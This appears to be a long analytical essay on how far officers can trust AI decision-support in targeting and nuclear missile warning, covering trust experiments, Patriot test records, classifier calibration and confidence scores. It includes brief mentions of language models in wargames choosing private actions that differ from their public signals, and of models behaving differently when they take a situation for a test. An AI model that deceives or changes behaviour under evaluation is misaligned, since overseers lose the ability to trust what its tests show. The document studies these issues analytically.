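The largest experimental study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross published online in July. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system for choosing targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

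*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that found algorithm aversion and no evidence of automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when human officers recommended them than when the AI system did. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

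This result is compatible with Burga's because the two studies made different comparisons. Burga compared people who had an AI adviser with people who had no adviser, while the Israeli study compared an AI source with a human one. Someone could be swayed by an AI and still be swayed more by a human officer. Preferring the human is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable. Some extra caution might be good judgment when the system is unfamiliar and civilian lives are at stake.

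The Israeli result suggests that military personnel become more skeptical of a machine as the harm from acting on it grows. This is mildly reassuring about false alarms of an attack, but personnel might doubt a true alarm for the same reason. However, participants were deciding whether to strike a target, where rejecting the AI's advice generally means missing one opportunity. In a nuclear crisis, an officer might believe that both accepting and rejecting the warning could lead to catastrophe.

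People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's post contrasted the finding with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about decisions made in seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the important choice about how far to rely on the system before any operator saw a target. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, and that even an unbiased operator who followed them would rely on it too much.

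None of these experiments tested serving missile warning crews, a NORAD commander or a head of government. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, criticizes the wider field's dependence on lay participants and finds that about a third of the studies only simulated the AI. The crisis wargames in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came somewhat closer to real decision-makers, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Pogrebna and Paul's workshop report, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026), still describes the effects of new technology on nuclear decisions as a neglected area.

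Researchers could test warning crews without a real attack by giving serving officers Burga's fifth crisis, adding a group with a human adviser, and letting the officers confer as they would on duty. The West Point cadets and Burga's participants each answered alone, whereas a warning assessment passes through several command centers. A skeptical colleague might stop an officer from deferring to the AI, but officers who had all watched the same AI succeed might reinforce one another's trust in it.

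## Can exercises and simulated attacks replace real ones?

Missile warning crews rehearse with simulated attacks, which supply cases that the real record lacks. The organizers know the right answer, so they can give the crew feedback the same day. They can also repeat an attack with one thing changed, such as a radar out of service, or make the machine fail on purpose. Deliberate failures may matter a good deal, since people in Burga's experiment deferred far less to an AI that had failed once during practice.

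Some practice seems to carry over to real use. American crews credited new training scenarios with part of their improvement between Iran's barrages of April and October 2024. But the people who wrote those scenarios could draw on the April barrage, and there is no comparable attack on which to base a nuclear exercise.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport security has the closest working example of mixing practice into real work. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Officers do not know which bags have one, and learn afterward whether the threat was fake. They therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. Many airports also use the images to measure how well officers detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger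 and colleagues.

An airport can count how many inserted weapons its officers catch, but real bombs turn up so rarely that the effect on detecting them is hard to measure. The best evidence that extra targets improve detection is still Becker and colleagues' laboratory study.

Even the count of inserted weapons caught can mislead. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough. An officer who catches 80 of 100 inserted weapons might have a true detection rate of about 71 to 87 percent, so a colleague who catches 85 may be no better. With the same 80 percent score over 1,000 images, the range narrows to about 77 to 82 percent. The study also recommends using a large library of images representing the items officers are supposed to find, and allowing for each item's difficulty, the angle of view, what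 lies on top of the item and how cluttered the bag is.

Some inserted images also look artificial. An officer who notices the bad editing instead of the bomb still gets full credit, and learns to look for something no real bomb will have. Because such flaws might undermine the method, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger gave security officers a simulated screening task with images from an international airport (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*).

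Both problems are harder in missile warning. An airport can X-ray a real gun and add the image to a scan of a bag that never contained it. Engineers could likewise add the recorded plume of a real missile to live satellite data, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear attack.

The second difficulty is that an inserted attack tests a crew fully only if the crew believes it is real, and a crew that believes this may set off another alert like the one in November 1979. Announcing the exercise avoids this risk, but then the crew knows that no missiles are coming. A compromise would be to give crews a batch of recorded cases on separate equipment, some with simulated attacks added and some without. The crews would know that the data was not live, but they would still have to work out which cases contained attacks. This would test their judgment, but not how they would behave when afraid.

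### Sixty out of sixty

If a system detects all 60 simulated attacks in a test, then by the rule of three, its miss rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to attacks similar to the simulated ones.

Suppose 80 percent of the attacks an enemy might launch resemble the simulated ones. The tests then support a hit rate of at least 76 percent (95 percent of 80), because the system might miss all the others. Running 6,000 tests without a miss would raise that minimum to almost 80 percent, but only a wider range of simulated attacks could raise it above 80. The 80 percent figure is a guess about the enemy, and the tests provide no evidence for it.

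The guess is especially dangerous when the same people, or people with the same beliefs, build both the simulator and the classifier, the software that sorts attacks from everything else. Designers might be sure, for example, that an enemy would attack only with hundreds of missiles. They write a simulator that produces huge salvos and a classifier that treats anything under 20 missiles as an error. The classifier scores 60 out of 60 in the test. If an enemy then fires five missiles at command centers, the classifier will dismiss them as an error. The test could not have revealed this mistake, because the designers had built the same assumption into the simulator.

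A separate team assigned to defeat the classifier would help, particularly if that team has never seen the designers' assumptions. But the two teams could still share blind spots, as separate programming teams do, because both would probably read the same intelligence reports about the enemy.

Exercises can also show how a system responds to a confusing event, but not how often such events happen. Engineers can simulate jamming, an unfamiliar rocket or a faulty chip and see whether each one produces an alarm. To turn those results into a false-alarm rate, they would have to know how often each event occurs in a crisis. They can't learn that from an exercise, because its designers choose how often each event occurs.

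Still, false alarms are the bigger unknown in a crisis, so a simulated crisis with dispersing forces and odd launches but no attack may be more useful to a crew than one more simulated attack. It would also keep crews from learning to assume that every alarm in an exercise signals an attack.

### The Patriot goes to war

The American Patriot missile system shows what can happen when a real attack follows simulated ones. Patriot shoots missiles down rather than providing strategic warning, but it also has to detect a missile, tell it from other objects and report the result.

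Engineers built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and adapted it in the 1980s to stop short-range ballistic missiles. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of an Army history, describes two early tests. In 1986 a Patriot intercepted a Lance, an American battlefield missile, and in 1987 a Patriot intercepted another Patriot that engineers had set up to fly like a recent tactical missile. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Hildreth (1992) reported to Congress that, according to the Army, a later, improved version called PAC-2 was completely successful in engineering tests against missile targets.

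In January 1991 Iraq began firing the Al-Hussein, a modified Soviet Scud, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for GAO, gives its speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had planned for. The Army and its contractor knew of the difference beforehand and had adjusted the software in less than a week.

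They were less well prepared for a missile that fell apart. The Iraqis had lengthened the Scud and shrunk its warhead to increase its range, and it often broke up as it came down. According to the Army history, five missiles could look like fifteen on a radar screen. The Lance and the modified Patriot were sound missiles that presumably stayed in one piece. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were launched at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. Poor Iraqi workmanship had accidentally produced an effective decoy, which a test designer trying to imagine a clever enemy's tactics could easily have missed.

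The most famous interception of the war was a false alarm. On January 18, 1991, television crews in Saudi Arabia described a Patriot shooting down a Scud, and 25 years later the Army's air defense school invited one of the soldiers involved to a commemoration. But Iraq fired no Scud there that night, according to Cotton and Lewis's *The Global Missile Defense Race*. The crew had fired after their system raised an alarm, and the explosion in the sky looked like a successful interception.

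GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes another failure, caused by a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer a battery operated. After running for over 100 hours, one battery at Dhahran looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Hundreds of short tests would not have revealed the error if engineers restarted the computer before each one. A warning system runs around the clock, so a night of simulated attacks on a freshly started copy could miss the same kind of fault.

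### Who counts the hits?

Official estimates of Patriot's success kept falling after the war.

| When | Whose figure | Scuds stopped, as a share of those engaged |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | US officials | 100% |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% |
| April 1992 | Army, warheads destroyed, "high confidence" only | 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO, strong evidence only | 9% |

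The Army's figures for March 1991 to April 1992 come from Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by physicists. (The House committee gives 52 percent for April 1992, apparently because it counts only destroyed warheads, while the 59 percent includes warheads that the Army thought Patriot had diverted or weakened.)

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that Patriot hit a Scud, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The rest of the Army's claims might have been true, but the data could not establish it, so the report does not conclude that Patriot hit only 9 percent of the Scuds.

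Patriot's computer was one source of the confusion. It recorded a probable kill when the interceptor exploded roughly where the computer had predicted the target would be. But Sullivan and colleagues report from GAO's review that the fuse could detonate at up to six times the distance at which the explosion would be effective, and the computer would still record a kill. Crews who judged Patriot by these kill reports would have trusted it far too much.

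The evidence from the ground was not much better. One Army study assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units never looked for any. Its damage data came from one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. Davis also found several cases where operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched.

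Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to check the claims with television footage. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), Postol reported about 25 clear misses over Saudi Arabia, most of them by hundreds of meters, and one clear hit on either a warhead or a piece of fuel tank. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed a success rate of at least 80 percent there. With three Patriots fired at each Scud on average, each Patriot would then have to hit about 42 percent of the time:

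1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 0.80

At that rate, fewer than one in 60,000 sets of 26 attempts would produce exactly one hit. Even if Patriot had stopped only 40 percent of the Scuds, the odds would be about 17 to 1 against such a result. This assumes that the filmed attempts were a random sample and that each Patriot hit or missed independently. Neither assumption is certain, but together they would have to be badly wrong for the 80 percent figure to be right.

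Critics disputed the video evidence. GAO (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered television footage unreliable for counting hits and misses, because it lacked depth and the picture was poor. Stein and Kantelis, both of Raytheon, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman argued in a later reply that Postol's criteria all but guaranteed a verdict of failure. They thought only one of the criteria was unambiguous. Lewis and Postol (1993) acknowledged that the cameras were hand-held and recorded only two dimensions.

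Sullivan and colleagues found most of the objections weak. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can't capture the moment of the explosion, and a Scud moves about 70 meters between frames. But Postol and Lewis counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times that distance. They scored 27 to 29 of the war's 44 or so engagements and found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army's 59 percent success rate would mean only 18 failures in all, so the two counts could not both be right, even if every unscored engagement was a success.

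Patriot probably performed very poorly, but nobody can give an exact success rate. Its units usually operated without data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. The Army's scores for individual Scuds remained classified, and one of the six physicists had reservations about whether the bright object in the videos was the warhead.

A real attack therefore does not automatically produce a usable record, because people may never find out what happened. The organizers of an exercise know exactly what happened, but they invented the attack. If anyone survived a nuclear war and could examine the warning logs, they would have the Army's problem on a much larger scale.

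### Better tests, lower scores

The PAC-3, Patriot's successor, allows a cleaner comparison because both sets of results come from tests. It hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests, which check whether the technology works at all. In operational tests, which are supposed to resemble combat, it hit fewer than half, mainly because of computer glitches, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). An officer who hears that a system passed its tests therefore learns little without knowing which kind they were.

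Cotton and Lewis collected 221 missile defense tests and 144 combat engagements through 2019. American systems succeeded in 72 percent of their tests, but Cotton and Lewis struggled to find a single clear success in combat by any country. The true combat rate was not necessarily near zero. The Army judged eight of nine Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003 to be successes and the ninth a probable one. Cotton and Lewis consider these good candidates but could not verify them. Their count also predates the large barrages of recent years.

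Scores in missile defense tests run high for several reasons. The defenders often know the target's characteristics and launch time. Organizers can call off a test for bad weather or a technical fault without counting it as a failure. In 2006 the U.S. Missile Defense Agency announced a successful interception, but the interceptor had struck only a glancing blow that would not have destroyed the warhead.

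A warning exercise can overstate a crew's ability in similar ways. If officers know that the exercise begins at nine, it doesn't test whether they would notice an attack at the end of a quiet night. If the organizers postpone it because a radar is down, they don't learn what the crew would have done without that radar.

### Models in place of missiles

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which is meant to protect the United States from a small number of intercontinental missiles, is much harder to test than Patriot. The Pentagon's independent testing office, known as DOT&E, reported that there were too few interceptors for annual flight tests. Computer models have to make up for the missing tests, but DOT&E explained for years why they were not an adequate substitute.

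In its report for 2017, DOT&E said it had complained every year since 2010 about models that lacked independent accreditation, a formal outside judgment that a model is good enough for a given purpose. The next year, it said it could not yet quantify the system's effectiveness, partly because the models lacked this accreditation. In its report for 2020, it described the models as improving but still "insufficient to support quantitative effectiveness and lethality assessments".

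Cotton and Lewis quote General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying he had "100 percent confidence" in American defenses against a North Korean missile. Hyten may have had good classified reasons for optimism, but the Pentagon's testers did not think they could calculate any percentage.

According to Defense Daily, the 2022 report found that the biggest challenge was representing realistic and emerging threats in tests. Designers can measure their own interceptor, but they have to infer an adversary's decoys and jamming from intelligence. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the testers were still worried about gaps in the models for new interceptors, and that the Missile Defense Agency had pulled funding from a modeling project.

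Assessing an attack warning system requires the same inference, but the model must also include what an adversary would do before launch, such as sabotaging a radar or staging false alarms. A missile defense model can leave this out because it can start with a missile already in flight.

### Synthetic missiles and AI-played crises

Developers can also use invented attacks to train machine learning systems. Northrop Grumman trained its false-track filter on real-world data, but no such data exist for a missile nobody has seen fly, or for a thousand launched together. Developers would have to compute those examples, for example by calculating the heat of a rocket plume, placing it over a real satellite image, and adding the effects of the atmosphere and the sensor's noise. They can produce as much of this synthetic data as they like, with each example labeled with the right answer.

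Developers can check how well a simulation imitates a single rocket. They could set aside every recording of one missile type, train the system on synthetic images of that type, and then test it on the real recordings. If the system recognizes them about as well as it recognizes missile types it learned from real recordings, the simulation has captured the features needed to recognize that missile. Satellites observe several real launches in a normal shift, so developers could repeat this check regularly.

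They could not do the same for a mass attack, because no recordings of one exist. The barrages from Iran offer a partial check at about 200 missiles. For larger attacks, a system might learn to rely on some feature found only in the synthetic images, such as unnaturally regular noise, much as an airport officer might learn to spot bad editing. If developers then tested it on images from the same simulator, it would score very well because those images would share that feature.

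A crisis is the hardest thing to simulate, because the leaders must be simulated too. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had language models play the leaders in 21 nuclear crises. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, against one another. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side affected knew it was an accident.

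The games lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as in the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. This material is attractive to designers of warning exercises because it contains bluffs, accidents and misunderstandings that a small team of writers might not think of, and a computer can produce more of it cheaply.

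Real leaders might not behave that way. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Small changes in the rules also had large effects. When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 to 75 percent, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 percent. A designer's estimate of how often crises lead to an attack would vary greatly depending on whether the scenario included a deadline.

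Payne considers such simulations useful "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning". Researchers can partly calibrate them by giving people the same games and by comparing the models' behavior with that of leaders in past crises. Agreement with the Cuban missile crisis, for example, would support the parts of a simulation that resemble that crisis. But no past crisis ended in a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so researchers have no case against which to check the last steps before an attack.

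Language models may also behave differently when they take a situation for a test, and they can misjudge whether it is one.

### Which parts of trust can practice calibrate?

Exercises are good for testing the parts of a warning system that work the same way whether or not the attack is real. Crews can find out how long confirmation takes, whether a message reaches every command post, and whether anyone notices when the satellites and radars disagree. An officer who has seen the system lose a data link 50 times during exercises and recover 45 times has good reason to trust it to recover from that kind of failure.

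Organizers could also test calibration directly by giving crews an AI adviser that is right 70 percent of the time in one series of exercises and 95 percent in another. They would not tell the crews either figure, and would check whether officers trusted the more accurate adviser more. Crews that trusted both equally would have what Lee and See call poor resolution. With practice, officers might learn to adjust their trust more quickly, and that skill could remain useful even if the real system's reliability in an attack is unknown.

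The military could estimate how much to discount exercise scores by comparing them with results from real events. Before the next regional missile war, it could record how many missiles of each type its crews detect in simulation and how many false tracks they report. It could then compare those figures with the crews' results in the war, using an independent list of what the enemy fired. If crews detected 98 percent of missiles in exercises and 90 percent in the war, the simulator would have understated the miss rate by a factor of five. Sullivan and colleagues recommend assigning technical staff to new weapons in combat to collect such data, since the crews are too busy. The discount for a nuclear attack could be larger, but an officer would at least have a measured starting point for detection and tracking.

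No such comparison is available for judging whether a launch is a deliberate nuclear attack. In an exercise, the author decides what the enemy intends and chooses the clues that point to it, so a correct answer shows only that the crew read those clues as the author intended.

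## What does the machine's own confidence score mean for an event it has never met?

On October 5, 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway, and its computer reported a missile attack at alarm level five, the highest level. The radar had been in service for less than a week.

Modern accounts often add that the machine was 99.9 percent certain. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) and Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013) both give this figure. Ahuja takes it from *Mechanizing Proof*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Coldwarscapes' *SAGE* (2011) quotes MacKenzie as writing that level five meant "99.9 percent certainty that a ballistic missile attack had been launched".

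Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, and Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues' *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* are official accounts written closer to the event. Both describe the level-five false alarm without giving a percentage. A visitor to NORAD's war room that day recalled being told only that level five meant an attack was likely. MacKenzie may have had a reliable source for the figure, but nobody can have measured it, because that would have taken about a thousand level-five alarms, all but one of them real attacks.

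The 99.9 percent figure more plausibly came from a calculation about radar noise. Weiner and Rocklin explain in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* that engineers understand radar detection well because they can model both a target's echo and the random noise in detail. They can therefore calculate how rarely noise alone would cross the alarm threshold. If 99.9 percent meant that the echoes were not noise, it may have been correct, because they came from the moon. But ruling out noise implies an attack only if nothing else can return a strong echo. The Air Force had told the designers to reject meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but apparently nobody thought of the moon.

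The designers expected objects up to about 3,000 miles away, whose echoes return within about a thirtieth of a second. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and the radar had presumably sent many more pulses by then. The software counted repeated echoes from one object as many separate objects, so the attack seemed to grow.

Other evidence pointed away from an attack, but the alarm level apparently reflected none of it. The computer predicted no impact points, which Ray and Wainstein and colleagues both mention when they report that NORAD treated the alarm as false. According to Ahuja, NORAD's deputy commander also considered that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and that the system was only four days old. The moon then took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, although planners expected a missile's entire flight to last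 33 to 46 minutes.

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas caused the next false alarms, then satellites and their fragments did. Each repair dealt with one source of false alarms, after that source had already caused one.

### Where the percentage comes from

A modern classifier computes a raw score for each category its developers have given it. Suppose that for some event the raw scores are 5 for nuclear attack, 1 for test launch and 0.6 for space launch. The usual next step, called softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

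score for attack = e^5 / (e^5 + e^1 + e^0.6) = 148.4 / 153.0 = 97%

During training, developers show the program examples with known answers and adjust it until the right category tends to get the largest share. The examples of nuclear attack have to be simulated.

The shares always add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for possibilities the developers did not list. If the sensors picked up the moon, this program would have to divide the 100 percent among attack, test launch and space launch, and could easily give one of them 97 percent. Adding an "other" category helps with the kinds of other events that appear in the training examples, but not necessarily with a new kind.

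Developers can also change the percentage without changing the evidence. In a common adjustment called temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number. Dividing by two turns the 97 percent above into 80 percent, and attack remains the top category. Developers choose the divisor by comparing past scores with what really happened.

### Checking scores against outcomes

The comparison works by grouping cases with similar scores. Suppose a program has given 1,000 tracks a score for being a real missile, and crews later established what each one was. These numbers are invented:

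| Average score | Tracks | Real missiles | Share that were real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 48 | 12% | 2 points |
| 30% | 100 | 27 | 27% | 3 points |
| 50% | 100 | 44 | 44% | 6 points |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 8 points |
| 95% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of tracks that were real against the program's score. The points lie on the diagonal if the program is perfectly calibrated and fall below it at high scores if the program is overconfident, as this one is. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share, weighted by the number of tracks in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 5, or 4 percentage points.

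Every row needs the third column. Without outcomes, the program still produces scores, but nobody can calculate a gap.

The weighting also means that a program can have a low calibration error and still be badly wrong about something rare. At 12 launches a day, a warning system would score about 4,380 launches a year. If it once gave a harmless launch a 97 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, that mistake would add about 0.02 points to the year's calibration error. A buyer who saw a calibration error of 1 point would learn almost nothing about the attack scores.

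A year without an attack is only a weak test of low attack scores. Suppose the program gave every launch that year a 0.001 percent chance of being an attack, and none was. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.07 percent, or 70 times the score. Officers can test high attack scores more strictly because they soon learn whether the missiles were real. The level-five alarm at Thule and the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, which carried the "highest" confidence, were both false. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such alarms are false, and they can't show how often such a score would be right if attacks did occur.

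### When the data change

Even a thorough check covers only the conditions under which developers collected the outcomes. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data a system receives in use. The inputs can change, as when a country fields a new rocket or an enemy jams a radar. The mix of events can also change, so that attacks become more likely even though every input looks the same as before.

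In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues measured how shift affects confidence scores. Among other tests, they trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures that were blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged. As the damage increased, the classifiers made more mistakes and their scores generally became less well calibrated. Temperature scaling worked well on pictures like those used to set it, but did worse than other methods on badly damaged ones.

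The study is old and its classifiers were small by current standards, so the size of its errors is weak evidence about a system built today. The point about temperature scaling is less dated, because developers who tune scores on peacetime launches fit them to peacetime conditions, and nothing in that procedure would correct them for a crisis. Ovadia and colleagues could measure the errors only because they knew what every damaged picture showed.

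*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, calls for better confidence measures because an AI's reliability can change quickly in a fast-changing situation, while people's trust tends to lag behind. A good confidence score could help people adjust their trust in time, but only if the score changes when the reliability does.

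### Would the remedies work in a first attack?

One way to make a score respond to strange inputs is to use an ensemble, which averages the answers of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Ensembles did best in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, with about five networks providing most of the benefit. The hope is that the networks will give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, because the training examples only push them toward the same answers on familiar ones.

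But the networks can fail together, as separately written programs can, because they all learn from the same training examples. Five copies of the Thule software would all have made the same mistake about the moon. An officer therefore has good reason to doubt the score when the networks in an ensemble disagree, but little reason to believe it just because they agree.

Developers can also add a separate detector that alerts the officer when an event does not resemble the training data. This works only if the detector measures the relevant kind of unfamiliarity, and some detectors have failed to do so. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how typical an image was of a collection of animals and vehicles. The models rated photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more typical than the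 animals and vehicles.

Many detectors instead reuse the classifier that sorts the known categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that this is a mistake in principle, not just in execution. A classifier learns the features that separate its categories and can ignore others, including those that distinguish a new kind of object. Its uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of novelty either, because it can be unsure about a familiar object and confident about a strange one. For example, a program that distinguishes missiles by brightness might confidently classify a bright fire as a missile.

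A mass attack would probably trigger a good detector, since nobody has seen a thousand missiles rise together. But so would a new rocket or an unusual exercise. If the detector flagged just 1 percent of 4,380 launches a year, it would raise about 44 flags a year, and an attack would add one more. The flag would show that the 97 percent had little support, but not whether the right figure was higher or lower. A small attack might not raise a flag at all. If an enemy fired a few well-tested missiles from its usual test site, only the intention would be new, and the sensors would detect familiar rockets in a familiar place.

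Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "test launch or space launch", instead of one answer with a score, and the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the truth at least, say, 99 percent of the time. To build the set, the method compares how strange the new event looks under each possible answer with how strange past events looked under their correct labels, and keeps each answer under which the new event is not exceptionally strange. The guarantee holds however the classifier works, but only if the past and new events are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A first attack that comes after decades of peace, at a time the enemy has chosen, breaks that assumption.

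The guarantee would be weak protection even if the assumption held. It covers all events together, so at 99 percent the method could be wrong about 44 of the year's 4,380 launches and still meet the guarantee, even if the only attack was among those 44.

A stricter version of the method gives a separate guarantee for each category. To rule out "nuclear attack" with a 1 percent error rate, it must find that the new event, if it were an attack, would be stranger than nearly all past attacks. With n past attacks, the smallest error rate at which it can rule one out is 1/(n + 1), so a 1 percent rate requires at least 99. With no past attacks, it can never rule one out, and every launch would get an answer like "test launch or nuclear attack". That answer reflects the evidence accurately but doesn't help an officer. Developers could use 99 simulated attacks instead, but the guarantee would then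 apply to attacks drawn from the simulator.

Researchers have extended the method to data from new conditions by giving more weight to past events that resemble those conditions. The weights depend on how much more often each kind of event occurs under the new conditions than it did before. Calculating them for a nuclear attack would require knowing how the enemy planned to carry it out.

### Language models that state a probability

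A language model asked how likely an attack is will give a number too, but it writes "97 percent" the way it writes the rest of its answer, one piece of text at a time. It also assigns an internal probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities may not match the number it writes.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how training can affect a model's internal confidence. On a multiple-choice exam, the original model's probabilities had a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points. After further training to make it a useful assistant, the error was 7.4 points.

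Stated confidence was much less reliable on harder questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading models of the time to answer thousands of expert-level questions and say how confident they were in each answer. The models were usually wrong but confident, with calibration errors of more than 70 points. Newer models get far more of these questions right, which leaves less room for overconfidence, so that figure shouldn't be applied to them.

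A more relevant test for attack warning would use forecasts. A military could ask a current model for the chance that a certain country will test a missile this month, or move bombers to another base, and compare hundreds of such answers with what happened. Good results would be evidence that the model's probabilities are informative for events like those. But the answer to "will this country launch a nuclear attack this month?" would have been no every time, so a model could score almost perfectly by always giving a tiny probability, even if it could not recognize the month when the answer was yes.

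An officer can ask the model the same question 20 times to check whether its answer is stable, and should distrust a number that jumps between 40 and 97 percent. But the answer will also be stable if the model misses the same possibility each time. If a language model summarizes the output of a warning classifier, the officer also needs to know whether the "97 percent" in the summary is the classifier's score or a figure the language model produced itself.

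### What an officer may read from "97 percent"

A score of 97 percent normally means that the event looked more like the attacks in the training data than an event scored at 60 percent did. An officer who also knows the share of attacks in those data can convert the score into a statement about the strength of the evidence.

Suppose developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and simulated false alarms, and that its scores are well calibrated on them. A score of 97 percent then means that the pattern is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32 times, as likely in a simulated attack as in a simulated false alarm. Combined with the rates of attacks and false alarms used earlier, and assuming that the system would pick up nearly every attack, this gives:

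| Situation | Chance of attack when the screen shows "97%" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary times: one attack a century, one serious false alarm a year | 24% |
| Crisis: 1% chance of attack a week, one false alarm a year | 94% |
| Same crisis, three false alarms a year | 85% |
| Same crisis, one false alarm a year, but real false alarms fit the pattern ten times as often as simulated ones | 63% |

The screen shows the same number in all four cases. The last row is the most worrying because it depends on how well the simulator imitates confusing events, which nobody can fully check in advance. An officer who doesn't know the mix of the training data can't even do the first step.

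The score would be easier to interpret if the machine broke it into parts. Marusich and colleagues recommend that systems combining many sources use confidence measures with several dimensions. They distinguish between uncertainty caused by the model and uncertainty caused by the data, and sort flaws in the data into categories such as corrupt, incomplete and inconsistent. These categories fit past false alarms quite well. The attack report from Thule was incomplete because it had no impact points. The messages of June 1980 were corrupt, and the screens at different command posts were inconsistent.

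For attack warning, a split score might look like this, with a guess at what it would have shown during the moon alarm:

| Part | What could check it today | Thule, October 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Regular equipment tests | Normal |
| Signal is not noise | Routine radar and satellite data | 99.9% |
| Match to known missile flights | Daily launches | Poor |
| Unfamiliarity | New rockets and other surprises | High |
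| Deliberate nuclear attack | Nothing | No number |

Someone looking at that last column would have had good reason to wait, even without knowing that Khrushchev was in New York. The first four parts also have records, so crews could learn from experience how far to trust each one. A single number combines those four with a fifth that has no record, so the fifth gains credibility from the others. DIU's request for a threat-tracking engine requires confidence scores but does not specify whether a score should have one part or several. NORAD's commander, whose own grade for an attack is a single word, might find the separate parts more useful than another summary.

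Splitting the score has drawbacks. An officer with two minutes has more to read, and one who already believes in the attack can seize on the part that supports that belief. Designers may also be tempted to multiply the parts into a single figure. This would be valid only if each part took the others into account, since a fault in a shared computer could affect several of them at once.

The separate parts of the score also have to cover what operators need to know. Given the simulated attack data from the November 1979 false alarm, a classifier trained on similar simulations would have reported a close match, nothing unfamiliar and no faulty sensors. The display would have helped only if it had also shown whether any of the sensors had detected a missile.

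## Does a fluent explanation supply judgment or only the feeling of it?

A language model could send a president a paragraph instead of a bare "97 percent". Here is an invented example:

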